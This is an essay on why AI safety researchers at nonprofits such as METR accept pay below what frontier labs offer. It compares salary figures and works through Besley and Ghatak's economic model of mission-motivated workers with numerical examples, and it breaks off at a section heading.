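# Mission-motivated workers and below-market pay in AI safety research

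## What safety researchers are paid and what counts as below market

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some safety researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofits, universities or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Many of them stay in those jobs even though they could earn more at a frontier lab, in some cases several times more.

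The usual explanation for why safety researchers accept below-market pay is that they care what the work is for. Economists call such a worker a motivated agent, meaning someone who gains from the success of a project whose mission they share, in addition to earning a wage. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much money these researchers give up, and whether they would give it up for any work that made AI safer or only for the kind they signed up to do. AI changes fast, and a line of research that looked promising two years ago may no longer look promising. An employer who has hired committed people at below-market pay may then find it hard to move them to other work.

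### The terms

A mission is what makes some people value the success of an organisation's work beyond the money they earn from it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that preceded its sale of shares to the public, commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. An engineer there who would be glad to see that happen even if they owned no shares cares about the mission. Plenty of people at profit-making companies, not just nonprofits, have a mission in this sense.

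A worker's outside option is the best alternative open to her, counting pay and everything else she values. For a researcher at a nonprofit, it might be a job at OpenAI that pays $1 million but is worth less than that to her because working on products she thinks are dangerous would trouble her. Her reservation wage is the lowest pay at which she would take a given job. If she would work at the nonprofit for $400,000 but not for $399,000, her reservation wage there is $400,000.

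The pay discount is the pay a worker gives up, compared with their best outside offer, because they value the mission. If a researcher with a $1 million outside offer takes a nonprofit job at $500,000 solely for the mission, her discount is $500,000 a year, even if she would have accepted a $600,000 cut. Somebody who takes the same job for the shorter hours, or to live near a sick parent, gives up just as much money but has no pay discount in this sense. Pay data show the gap but seldom the reason for it. Economists' formal account of why the discount arises starts from the same comparison between a job and the outside option.

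A research agenda is a line of research based on particular methods and a particular view of what will make AI safe. In a redirection, an organisation moves staff from one agenda to another while keeping the same broad goal. For example, a nonprofit might close its interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, and ask those people to build tests for dangerous abilities because it now thinks tests will reduce more risk. Mission drift occurs when an organisation moves away from the goal its staff joined to pursue. The same nonprofit would be drifting if it assigned the team to customer-service software because banks pay well for it, though the reassigned staff might see little difference between the two moves.

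### Pay at nonprofits

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Its job adverts are the clearest evidence of what a well-funded safety nonprofit pays. *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a March advert for research posts, lists a range of $285,548 to $503,116 a year. *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists the same range in round numbers. *Member of Technical Staff, Research* lists a lower base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with a note that METR would consider paying well above that for very experienced and exceptional people.

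In 2024 METR offered research scientists between $158,000 and $365,000. The bottom of that range has since risen by about 80% and the top by 38%. METR's *Careers* page now lists "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs" as the first benefit.

METR is probably not typical. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a younger nonprofit that works on standards for auditing AI companies. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which was to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That planned budget comes to about $464,000 per person per year, less than METR's best-paid researchers earn. It also has to cover the office, travel and other expenses, so the average salary must be lower, perhaps much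 lower.

### Pay at universities, government bodies and labs

The most convenient pay figures for universities and labs come from *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), a May newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI estimates that a postdoctoral researcher earns around $50,000 a year, most researchers at frontier labs around $1 million, and a handful of stars above $30 million. These are ballpark estimates, as Epoch AI says. The postdoc figure comes from US National Science Foundation data, the lab figure from pay for two middle grades of researcher at OpenAI listed on Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data, and the figure for stars from news reports.

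Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, treat the offer as a symptom of a mistaken belief in lone geniuses. Another Meta recruit, whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, left after a year.

Epoch AI explains such sums with an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen. When one person's work reaches an enormous market, and several slightly worse people cannot replace one slightly better person, a small difference in ability produces a huge difference in pay. A researcher who improves ChatGPT's model improves it for nearly a billion users. Labs also have limited computing power for experiments, so they value people who can choose the right ones to run. On this account, a large part of what a lab pays for talent reflects the lab's reach, which matters when estimating what a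 safety researcher forgoes. METR has no comparable customer base, so it could not earn back a $30 million salary even if the researcher were as good as the lab believed.

*Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports an average compensation cost of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, based on the company's updated prospectus. That is equivalent to about $1.28 million a year, and the $1.7 billion total implies a staff of roughly 5,300.

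Anthropic's $1.28 million and METR's $503,116 measure different things, so it would be a mistake to subtract one from the other. METR's figure is a fixed cash salary. Lab researchers also get a salary, but much of their pay is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. These typically arrive over several years, and their value depends on what the company is worth when the employee can sell. Anthropic's figure is the average personnel cost across all employees, including salespeople and recruiters, so researchers may well cost more than the average. Accountants also value the shares in that figure by their own rules, and an employee whose shares later doubled or halved would have received a quite different amount from what the accounts show.

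Government bodies cannot offer shares, which puts them at a disadvantage apart from any difference in salary. In the United States, the people planning oversight of AI companies seem to have partly given up on government as an employer of testers. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that most of them expect bureaucracy to make a public agency too slow and politics to interfere with its staffing and funding. State governments, which have passed the only laws on the subject so far, have smaller budgets than the federal government.

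### Below which market?

The table compares METR's top advertised salary with several other figures. These figures measure different things, as labeled, so the last column is approximate.

| Comparison | Dollars a year | METR's $503,116 is |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher, pay (Epoch AI) | about 50,000 | ten times as much |
| METR research scientist in 2024, top salary (METR) | 365,000 | 1.4 times as much |
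| AVERI, planned spending per member of staff (Fortune) | about 464,000 | slightly more |
| Typical frontier-lab researcher, pay with equity (Epoch AI) | about 1,000,000 | half |
| Anthropic, average compensation cost per employee (Kabir) | about 1,280,000 | 39% |
| Star researcher, pay with equity (Epoch AI) | over 30,000,000 | under 2% |

Whether a METR researcher is underpaid depends on the comparison. METR pays far more than a postdoc earns, and a programmer at an ordinary software company would probably earn more by moving there, even at the bottom of its range. Half a million dollars looks like a sacrifice only when compared with pay at the frontier labs, and that comparison is fair only for people whom a lab would hire.

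Whether a salary is below market depends on what that particular person could earn elsewhere. A philosopher who retrained in AI policy, and whose realistic alternative is a lectureship, gives up no income by joining a nonprofit at $200,000. An engineer who left OpenAI for the same nonprofit at the same salary may be giving up most of a million dollars a year. An outsider could not tell from their salaries alone which of them was there for the mission.

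It also means that the safety researchers whose pay needs explaining are mostly at nonprofits, in government and at universities, rather than inside frontier labs. Epoch AI's $1 million figure and Anthropic's average are not specific to safety teams, but a lab would have to pay its safety staff far less than their colleagues before they counted as low-paid by ordinary standards. Some of them may still have a pay discount, even a large one, but they are rich either way. Epoch AI mentions Meta's alleged $100 million packages for researchers at OpenAI, and anyone who turned one down because of what Meta would do with the work gave up more money than the whole staff of METR earns.

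### What one researcher gives up

An experienced research engineer who designs and runs tests of AI models might earn $503,116 a year at METR, the top of its range, or about $1 million including equity at OpenAI, if it hired her at one of the middle grades behind Epoch AI's estimate. By choosing METR, she would give up about $497,000 a year before tax, or half of the OpenAI pay. METR matches retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, which narrows the gap slightly, though federal limits keep the match well below 8% of a salary that size. Tax narrows the gap more, because roughly half of the extra income would go in tax at Californian rates, leaving an after-tax difference closer to $250,000.

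If METR's claim about matching base salaries is right, nearly the whole gap is equity, so its size is uncertain. The researcher's forgone pay would fall to about $250,000 before tax if OpenAI's shares lost half their value, and rise to about $1 million if they doubled. A researcher who chose METR in 2023 could not have known how much she was giving up. People who joined a nonprofit a few years ago may have given up far more than they meant to, because the labs' valuations rose so much afterwards.

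The pay gap is larger at the bottom of METR's range, but it is a less reliable measure of what an employee gives up. An engineer on $285,548 earns about $714,000 less than the typical lab researcher, but METR presumably pays her less than her higher-paid colleague because she has less experience, and a lab might well reject her or offer her much less than $1 million. Nobody knows what a lab would offer her, if anything, until she applies.

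None of this shows how much of the $497,000 is a pay discount in the strict sense, because that depends on why she stayed.

### Reasons for staying outside the labs

The most commonly given reason is independence. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR. Business Insider's story about visiting her in July 2026 is the basis of *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Barnes said she had realised while still at OpenAI that the field needed a research organisation free to judge AI companies from outside. METR's president, Chris Painter, said its staff answer to the public, not to any company. METR refuses money from frontier labs and their employees.

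METR openly acknowledges that its independence is limited, because the companies it assesses give it access to their models and the computing credits to run them. Still, it calls accurate and impartial assessment its highest priority, and an OpenAI employee could hardly offer such an assessment of OpenAI. Brundage makes a similar case for AVERI in *The Launch of AVERI*, where he writes that a technology with such high stakes needs guardrails, and that the companies should not be the only ones certifying that the guardrails are solid. A person who believes this cannot do the job she thinks important from inside a lab, whatever the lab pays, so her mission and her choice of employer are hard to separate.

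In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026), academics from the University of Texas and Stanford, describe friends and colleagues leaving for the companies. They worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. They also acknowledge that they are missing more than money. People at the labs use models months ahead of anything the public can get, and the median researcher at OpenAI has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. For a curious person, these tools may be harder to turn down than the shares. They are part of the outside option along with pay, so the sacrifice is larger than a pay table would suggest.

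Researchers also like to publish. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. They want universities to stop bidding for stars and to compete on intellectual freedom and the integrity of their missions. But a researcher who accepts lower pay so that she can publish may be seeking recognition from her peers rather than serving a mission. Nonprofits and universities usually offer both a mission and the chance to publish, so some of what looks like devotion to AI safety is likely to be an ordinary academic wish to publish.

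These reasons should be treated with some caution, because people who have turned down a lot of money would naturally like the refusal to look principled, and someone who never had a lab offer could give the same reasons. Many of their peers have chosen industry. Sanders and Schneier report a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Those young researchers could also have stayed for independence, freedom to publish and the public good. The stated reasons probably do motivate the people who give them, but those people are a minority of those who have the choice.

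### Half a million dollars and not enough applicants

Barnes told Business Insider that she would like METR, which had 35 staff, to be several times larger. She said it can raise the money but is held back by a shortage of talent. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said the shortage already limits which questions it can study, especially about how models reason internally. He said he would be happy to see the whole field grow tenfold.

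Auditors also complain of a shortage of skilled people. They check, from outside industry and government, whether AI companies follow their own safety rules and how much risk their models pose. Illinois passed a fairly light auditing requirement in July 2026. A bill in Massachusetts would go much further, requiring yearly compliance audits and an independent assessment of catastrophic risks about every four months. Irwin writes that too few people have the skills to staff such a regime, and that training more may take longer than many realise. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of those skills at the University of Texas, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though she did not think the problem insurmountable. In Congress, Representative Sara Jacobs is working on a bill that would have the government do some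 of the auditing while independent auditors build capacity.

Barnes's claim that the limit is talent and not money may be too simple, because the number of people METR can hire depends partly on what it pays. A shortage at $503,116 might disappear at $1 million. If the labs employ most of the people who could do METR's work, METR could in principle hire them away by paying more. This objection has some merit, since Painter pointed out that METR's pay is close to the companies' except that it comes without stock, and on the figures above the stock is worth about as much as the salary.

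But Painter also thought that more lab employees might join METR at its current pay if a clear regulatory system came into being, which does not fit an explanation based only on pay. Regulation would change only how much the work mattered, because an auditor whose findings carry legal weight gets more done than one who depends on companies' invitations. People who would move for that reason value the project's success, which is what makes someone a motivated agent. Frazier's point is about the supply of qualified people. If only a few hundred people in the world can do a job, higher pay at METR mostly moves them between employers. It may put them where they do more good, but it will not by itself produce the staff that Massachusetts would need.

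### Whether donors could pay more

METR is funded by donations, so its salaries depend on what donors will support. Donors could support much higher salaries. Raising the pay of each of METR's 35 staff by $500,000 would cost about $17.5 million a year and bring the best-paid among them level with a typical lab researcher. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, another nonprofit doing similar safety work, runs on a $36 million grant. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Redwood's donor, Coefficient Giving, predicted that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually.

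Berger's number is a projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic did so on 19 November, as the Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Only some of the money will go to AI safety, and donors may have reasons to keep salaries where they are. They may think the money is better spent hiring a second researcher at $500,000 than giving the first one a raise, or fear that pay comparable to the labs' would attract people who care about little besides money. Whether that fear is justified depends on who applies at each wage, which the pay figures alone don't show.

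Stan observes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' stock market value. When Anthropic's shares rise, donors get richer, but nonprofits have to compete with higher pay. When the shares fall, both effects reverse. AVERI has accepted gifts from current and former non-executive employees of frontier labs, who Brundage said would "love to see more accountability". METR turns such gifts down, which protects the independence that draws people to work there but cuts it off from some of the donors with the most to give.

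## Why a worker who shares the mission costs less to hire

### Pay and the features of a job

Economists explain that one job can pay less than another that the same person could do because pay adjusts to make up for what people like or dislike about the work. They call these adjustments compensating differentials. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who noticed that public hangmen earned higher wages for an unpleasant task. Sherwin Rosen, the economist behind the superstar theory of lab pay, turned it into a formal model. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015) sets out that model for students at MIT.

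Rosen treated a job as two sales at once. The worker sells her labour and buys the features of the job, and the wage is the difference between the two. In his example, some jobs are clean and others are dusty, and each worker needs a different amount of extra pay to be as well off in a dusty job as in a clean one. The workers who mind dust least take the dusty jobs, and the pay gap settles where just enough of them are willing. The gap therefore equals the extra pay required by the last worker the dusty employers need. Workers in dusty jobs who mind dust less than she does get more than it would have taken to hire them, and economists call the excess a rent.

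Workers will accept lower pay for a mission, as they will for clean air, but they probably disagree more about what a mission is worth. Suppose four researchers each have a $1 million offer from a lab. To work at a safety nonprofit, one would give up $600,000, another $400,000, another $200,000 and the last nothing. If the nonprofit pays everyone the same, it can hire one of them for $400,000. To hire two, it must pay each $600,000, and to hire three, $800,000, because the salary has to be high enough for the least devoted person it needs. The pay discount therefore shrinks as the organisation grows. METR, whose founder would like it to be several times larger, may already have hired the people who would accept the deepest pay cuts.

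Rosen (1996), in *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets*, stressed that labor markets sort people by taste as well as set wages. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) support this with recent evidence. They find that workers agree about which firms pay the most but not about which they would rather work for, and that features other than pay account for half of the variation in a given worker's wages.

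Older tests gave the theory less support. Williams describes a 1977 study in which Robert Lucas combined earnings data with a government dictionary of more than 14,000 jobs. Repetitive jobs did pay more, as predicted, but physically demanding jobs generally paid less. The usual explanation is that able people give up some of the pay they could earn in exchange for pleasant conditions, so pleasant jobs often pay well too.

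Barriers to entry can also cause a pay gap, whatever workers' preferences are. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets found that American physicians earned about 32% more than dentists, although four times as many people applied to medical school as to dental school. They attributed most of the excess to the American Medical Association, which limited the number of doctors. Similarly, if a frontier lab turns away capable people who would like to work there, part of the gap between its pay and a nonprofit's comes from a barrier to entry, and those people aren't giving up the lab's pay for a mission.

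### A contract with a motivated worker

Rosen's model takes effort for granted, but an employer can't easily see how hard a researcher is thinking. In their 2005 paper *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, London School of Economics economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak address this problem by considering one employer, one worker and one project that either succeeds or fails.

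The employer gains π if the project succeeds. For a company this is profit, and for a nonprofit it may be the value its leaders place on the result. The worker gains θ from success if she shares the mission, and nothing beyond her pay if she doesn't. She chooses her effort e, a number between 0 and 1 that is also the project's chance of success. Effort lowers her payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit is harder on her than the one before.

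The employer can see whether the project succeeded but not how hard the worker tried, so it pays her a fixed wage w, plus a bonus b if the project succeeds. The worker has no savings, so the employer can't fine her for failure or push the fixed wage below the minimum she needs to live on. It also doesn't want to pay more than that minimum, because a fixed wage doesn't make her work harder.

Her expected payoff is e(b + θ) + w − e²/2. A little more effort brings her closer to b + θ, the total she gains from success, and costs her e for each unit added. She stops where the two are equal:

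e = b + θ

A worker's commitment to the mission can replace part of her bonus. If she cares enough about the result to put in 0.2 of effort unpaid, the employer can cut the bonus by 0.2 and get the same work.

### How large the bonus should be

The employer's expected gain is (π − b)e − w, which becomes (π − b)(b + θ) − w when the worker chooses effort e = b + θ. A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer with less of the gain from it. The job must also be worth at least u to the worker. This is her outside option, which in this model is the value of her best alternative minus the cost of the effort it demands.

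If her alternatives are poor, the employer can forget about u and pick the bonus that suits it best. Its gain changes with the bonus at the rate π − θ − 2b, which is zero when

b = (π − θ)/2

The bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer (π) and to the worker (θ). Suppose π = 0.7 and the fixed wage is zero. A worker with θ = 0 gets a bonus of 0.35 and supplies effort of 0.35. A worker with θ = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.25 and supplies effort of 0.45. Her expected pay is only slightly lower, at 0.1125 instead of 0.1225, because she earns her smaller bonus more often. The employer benefits mostly from her extra effort, and its expected gain rises from 0.1225 to 0.2025.

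Sometimes the worker cares more about the result than the employer does (θ > π). The formula would then give a negative bonus, a penalty for succeeding, so the employer does best by paying no bonus. She supplies effort of θ for the fixed wage alone. A devoted volunteer working for a half-interested manager is in roughly this position. The worker leaves once the value of her alternatives, u, exceeds θ²/2 + w.

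Researchers with lab offers have good alternatives, and for them neither of those contracts is enough. At the effort she chooses, the worker's payoff is (b + θ)²/2 + w. The employer has to raise the bonus until this equals u, which gives

b = √(2(u − w)) − θ

The square root is the bonus that an unmotivated worker with the same outside option would need, and the motivated worker accepts θ less. Her effort is √(2(u − w)), which doesn't contain θ, so she works as hard as an unmotivated colleague would, and the employer benefits only by paying her less. Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, remarks that the bonus here "taxes away" her motivation. Her total payoff is u, the same as if she were unmotivated, because the employer captures the whole value of her motivation through lower pay.

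### An example, and what happens when outside pay rises

This example keeps π at 0.7 and the fixed wage at zero, and sets the outside option at 0.18. A worker would get that much from a commercial employer whose project is worth 0.6 if competition forced the employer to pay her the full 0.6 as a bonus. She would supply effort of 0.6 and expect to earn 0.36, which leaves 0.18 after subtracting her effort cost of 0.18.

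To match this, the mission employer must pay an unmotivated worker a bonus of 0.6, so her expected pay is also 0.36. A worker with θ = 0.2 needs a bonus of only 0.4, and at the same effort her expected pay is 0.24. Her discount is 0.12, which is θ (the value she places on success) times e (the chance of success). If the project will almost certainly fail, the discount is very small even when the worker cares a great deal about it.

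If the commercial project becomes worth 0.8, as an AI researcher's work might after a boom, the outside option rises to 0.32 and nothing else changes.

| Outside option u | Worker's θ | Effort | Bonus | Expected pay | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.32 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

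The motivated worker's pay has to double, from 0.24 to 0.48, even though she cares about the mission as much as before. Her discount grows a little, to 0.16, because she works harder and so expects to enjoy success more often. But the discount falls from a third to a quarter of what an unmotivated worker would cost.

The employer can no longer afford the unmotivated worker, who would need a bonus of 0.8 for a project worth 0.7. No other mix of wage and bonus would help, because she and the employer can together produce at most 0.245 after the cost of her effort, and she can get 0.32 elsewhere. If commercial work became worth more than 0.9 (π plus θ), the employer would lose the motivated worker too.

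So motivation lowers pay, but pay still depends on the outside market. METR's salaries look consistent with this. They have risen since 2024, while pay at the labs was rising sharply, and there is no reason to think its staff came to care less about the mission over those two years. Better funding could also explain the rise.

Outside pay matters this much only when commercial employers are short of workers. If there are more workers than commercial jobs, a motivated worker's alternative is unemployment, so a rise in commercial pay doesn't change what the mission employer must offer. Very few experienced AI researchers face that alternative now, though junior researchers whom no lab will hire may.

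Besley and Ghatak find support for the prediction in American hospitals. As managed care spread and increased competition among hospitals, nonprofit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance. In the model, nonprofits do this when for-profit rivals become more profitable and bid for the same managers. But more competition gives a hospital's board other reasons to care about its finances, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

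### Why people and employers pair off by mission

Workers who care about a mission don't all care about the same one, so Besley and Ghatak model two missions, neither better than the other, and include workers who care only about money. A motivated worker gains more from success at an employer that shares her mission than at one that pursues the other.

Suppose one nonprofit studies the internal workings of models, another tests models for dangerous abilities, and each has hired someone who would rather do the other's work. Each worker's θ is 0.05 at her current employer and would be 0.2 at the other. With π = 0.7 and the outside option back at 0.18, each nonprofit pays a bonus of 0.55 and expects to gain 0.09. If the workers swapped jobs, each nonprofit could pay a bonus of 0.4 and expect to gain 0.18. The mismatch can't last, because either nonprofit could offer the other's employee slightly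 more than 0.4 and leave both her and itself better off.

The general proof is similar. Besley and Ghatak call an arrangement stable if no employer and worker could both do better by leaving their present partners for each other. Suppose two mission employers each have the other's natural recruit and neither wants to switch. At equal cost, each employer would prefer the worker who shares its mission, so that worker must be more expensive than the one it has. But two workers can't each be more expensive than the other, so only an arrangement in which everyone matches is stable.

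Organisations get more out of the money they spend when their staff share their mission. Among mission-driven organisations whose staff have equally poor alternatives, those paying the largest bonuses should be the least productive, because a large bonus is a sign that the staff don't share the mission. A larger bonus would still make any particular person work harder.

Besley and Ghatak assume an ideal market in which nobody has to spend time searching and there are exactly as many committed workers as jobs for them. Neither is true of AI safety. If several nonprofits compete for too few committed researchers, they will bid up pay, and the researchers will get some of the value a single employer could have kept.

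The model also divides mission employers sharply from profit-making ones, although Besley and Ghatak acknowledge that private firms often adopt missions. This matters a lot for AI safety. Suppose the commercial employer offering a bonus of 0.6 is a lab, and a researcher with θ = 0.2 thinks success there would serve her mission as well as success at the nonprofit would. Her effort at the lab would be 0.8 and her outside option would be 0.32 instead of 0.18, so the nonprofit would have to match the lab's bonus of 0.6 in full. The nonprofit therefore gets a discount from people who think, as many at METR do, that the work has to happen outside the companies, but not from someone who believes she can do equally good safety work at Anthropic.

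### Working for a cause and giving to it

A safety researcher who wants to help METR could take a higher-paying lab job instead of working there and donate the difference in pay. If donating were as good as working there, committed people might do this, and nobody would see a pay discount.

In the example with an outside option of 0.18, a motivated worker can help the project equally by joining the mission employer or by donating to it. If she joins, she gives up 0.12 in pay. If she stays in her commercial job and donates 0.12, the mission employer can use the money to cover the extra cost of an unmotivated replacement who works just as hard. If she cares only about the project's success, she should be indifferent between the two options.

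Besley and Ghatak give two reasons why donating is still likely to be an imperfect substitute for doing the work oneself. First, people may value their own part in the work as well as its result, a feeling economists call a warm glow. Second, a donor, like an employer, can't see what her money is buying. The people she pays for may not try as hard as she would, or may spend their time on things she thinks unimportant.

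METR also has to find someone else to hire with the gift. If it really is short of people and not of money, another half a million dollars won't let it hire another researcher. METR won't take money from an engineer at OpenAI at all, so she can support it only by working there.

But where good replacements are easy to find, a worker who cares only about results should demand almost as much pay as anyone else, since the project would do nearly as well without her. Equally devoted workers can therefore accept a large pay cut or none, depending on how much difference they think they make.

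### Bonuses, salaries and shares in research jobs

In Besley and Ghatak's model, every employer pays the same fixed wage, and a worker who shares the mission costs less only because they accept a smaller bonus. Pay in AI research looks similar, since METR says its researchers give up mostly equity and little salary. For-profit hospitals likewise rely more on bonuses, relative to base salary, to pay their managers than nonprofit hospitals do.

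The resemblance is partly coincidental. A nonprofit has no shares to offer, however committed the worker is. A lab's equity also isn't much like a bonus for a successful project, because one researcher among thousands of staff can seldom do much to change the company's value. Shares that vest over several years do more to keep people from leaving than to make a particular experiment succeed.

The nonprofit form may also help to produce the discount. In a chapter of *The Nonprofit Sector*, the handbook edited by Powell and Bromley, Ghatak mentions a theory that organisations choose this form to attract motivated people who will work for less. A nonprofit can't distribute its surplus to owners, and somebody who takes a $500,000 pay cut for the sake of AI safety would presumably feel foolish if the savings went to shareholders.

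The motivated worker costs less even when the employer pays no bonus. If the employer could observe effort and require a level of 0.6, it could pay the unmotivated worker a flat salary of 0.36 and the motivated one 0.24, the same discount of 0.12 as before. This makes the model easier to apply to research jobs, where flat salaries are normal, and it means that comparisons should use total pay.

If nobody can observe effort, however, a flat salary gives an unmotivated worker no reason to try, while a motivated one still supplies θ. But Besley and Ghatak (2014), in *Solving Agency Problems*, point out that in real workplaces, promotion and offers from other firms reward good performance even when the contract doesn't. For example, a METR researcher whose published work impresses the labs can expect them to get in touch about a job.

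Bonuses for good research work poorly when success is hard to recognise. In Ghatak's 2026 lecture, the employer sees only a signal of whether the project succeeded, and the signal is right with probability q. With a bonus of b, the worker's effort is b(2q − 1) + θ. If the signal is right three times out of four, the bonus has half its usual effect on effort. If it is right only half the time, the bonus has no effect, and all the effort comes from the worker's motivation, θ. It may take years to learn whether a method for testing AI models prevented any harm, so the signal is probably less accurate in safety research than in selling advertisements.

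Bonuses can even do harm when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. A nonprofit that paid its testers for each report they finished would get more reports, but less of the slow checking that nobody counts. In Ghatak's version of this problem, a motivated worker puts some effort into the unmeasured part for its own sake, and a larger bonus for the measured part draws her away from it if the two compete for her energy. *Prosocial motivation and incentives* (Besley and Ghatak, 2018) concludes that choosing the right people matters especially in such jobs. *Moral Sentiments in Market Economies* (Besley and Ghatak, 2026) argues similarly that the motives of the people developing AI will matter a great deal, because no one can foresee most of its uses and governments will mostly react after the fact.

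### When the employer can't see who is motivated

Several of the model's simplifications matter little. For instance, Besley and Ghatak assume that workers don't mind risk. Real people do, but accounting for this would move some pay from the bonus to the salary without removing the discount. The assumption that everyone has equal ability is more serious, since a low salary might put off the best researchers as well as the greedy ones.

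The 2005 model also assumes that employers know exactly how much each worker cares about the mission, and its results depend heavily on that assumption. In the example, the employer offers a bonus of 0.6 to the unmotivated worker and 0.4 to the motivated one. If workers could choose between the two offers, the motivated worker would take the 0.6 as well, so she has a reason to hide her motivation until she has signed. With the higher bonus, her effort would rise to 0.8 and her payoff would rise from 0.18 to 0.32, while the employer's expected gain from hiring her would fall from 0.18 to 0.08.

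Besley and Ghatak (2016) find in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation* that when motivation is hidden and people work in teams, no set of contracts will lead motivated and unmotivated workers to choose different contracts. For any given bonus, the motivated worker tries harder and so collects it more often. A large bonus is therefore worth more to her than to her unmotivated colleague, but the employer wants to give her a smaller one.

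The employer can offer the 0.4 alone. An unmotivated worker who took it would get a payoff of 0.08, well below her outside option of 0.18, so she stays away. If her alternatives were worth only 0.05, she would take the job, and the employer couldn't tell her from motivated workers. This fits Besley and Ghatak's argument in the 2026 paper that selecting motivated workers becomes easier as other jobs improve. So although high lab pay makes committed people more expensive for safety nonprofits to hire, it also helps nonprofits identify them, because anyone with a real lab offer who still applies at half the pay is less likely to be there for the money.

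### When motivation changes

The original model treats θ as fixed for each person. Besley and Ghatak's 2014 review discusses reasons to doubt this, including an experiment in which college students worked on an interesting puzzle. Unpaid students spent more time on the puzzle and reported more interest in it than paid students did. If pay can weaken motivation, an employer that raises bonuses to compete with the labs may lose some of the effort it used to get for free.

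Motivation can also spread from one worker to another. *The Evolution of Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2017) studies firms in which existing staff shape the attitudes of newcomers. Small bonuses make becoming a motivated worker more attractive, and having more motivated workers lets the firm keep bonuses small. Ghatak's lecture describes later work with Linchuan Xu in which new recruits all arrive selfish and colleagues win some of them over. Whether the firm benefits from sticking to its mission then depends on its initial share of motivated workers. Above a certain share, commitment builds until everyone is motivated, while a firm that starts below it may end up with no mission. A small nonprofit that hired very quickly might conceivably fall below that share and risk losing its mission.

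Employers can spend money on strengthening workers' motivation directly, but Ghatak and Wahhaj argue that such spending has diminishing returns, whereas each extra dollar of bonus adds the same amount of effort. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the resulting motivation (θ) either, and Ghatak lists this among the field's open questions.

The most important limitation for an employer that may need to change direction is that pay reveals θ only for a person's current work. Suppose two researchers both accept 0.24 to study the internal workings of models. One cares about reducing the risk from AI and would value success at testing models just as highly. The other cares about this particular line of research and would place no value on success at testing. Their contracts and work are identical until the employer asks them both to switch to testing.

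## How much pay people give up for a mission

In Besley and Ghatak's model, the pay discount depends on θ, the value a worker places on her project's success. Economists can't observe θ, so they have looked for the discount itself in job offers, wage records and experiments. The ideal test would be to watch one person choose between two jobs that differed only in their mission, but no study has quite done this. The studies also measure different effects. In some, people accept less money, while in others more people apply at the same wage or the same people work harder. Only the first is a pay discount, though employers may value the others just as much.

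### Scientists with several job offers

Comparing the pay of different people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose a strong biologist could earn $100,000 at a company that lets her publish her research or $120,000 at one that keeps it secret, and a weaker biologist could earn $70,000 or $84,000. Each would take a pay cut of about 17% to publish. But if the strong one takes the publishing job at $100,000 and the weaker one takes the secretive job at $84,000, it will look as if companies pay extra to people who publish.

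Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compares job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist, since biologists often receive several before accepting one. The offers that gave them more freedom to do science paid less, even when Stern left out university jobs. The result depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person, which suggests that abler scientists get both more freedom and more money.

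The studies that Sanders and Schneier cite estimate that scientists accept roughly 20% less pay to be allowed to publish. That is a market price, and an individual scientist may value publishing at much more or much less. Sauermann and Roach's *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014) used data on more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up. These candidates had not yet had to turn down a real salary, and some might have changed their minds when they did.

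Freedom to publish is a different benefit from a mission. *The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of Sauermann and Roach's work, comes closer to separating the two. Scientists who valued publishing mainly for their job prospects needed less extra pay to give it up than those who wanted to advance knowledge, presumably because money makes up for a lost career benefit better than for a lost chance to serve a cause. More able scientists also needed more extra pay to give up publishing, so the people METR most wants to hire may care most about it, whatever they think of METR's mission.

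### Asking workers to name their price

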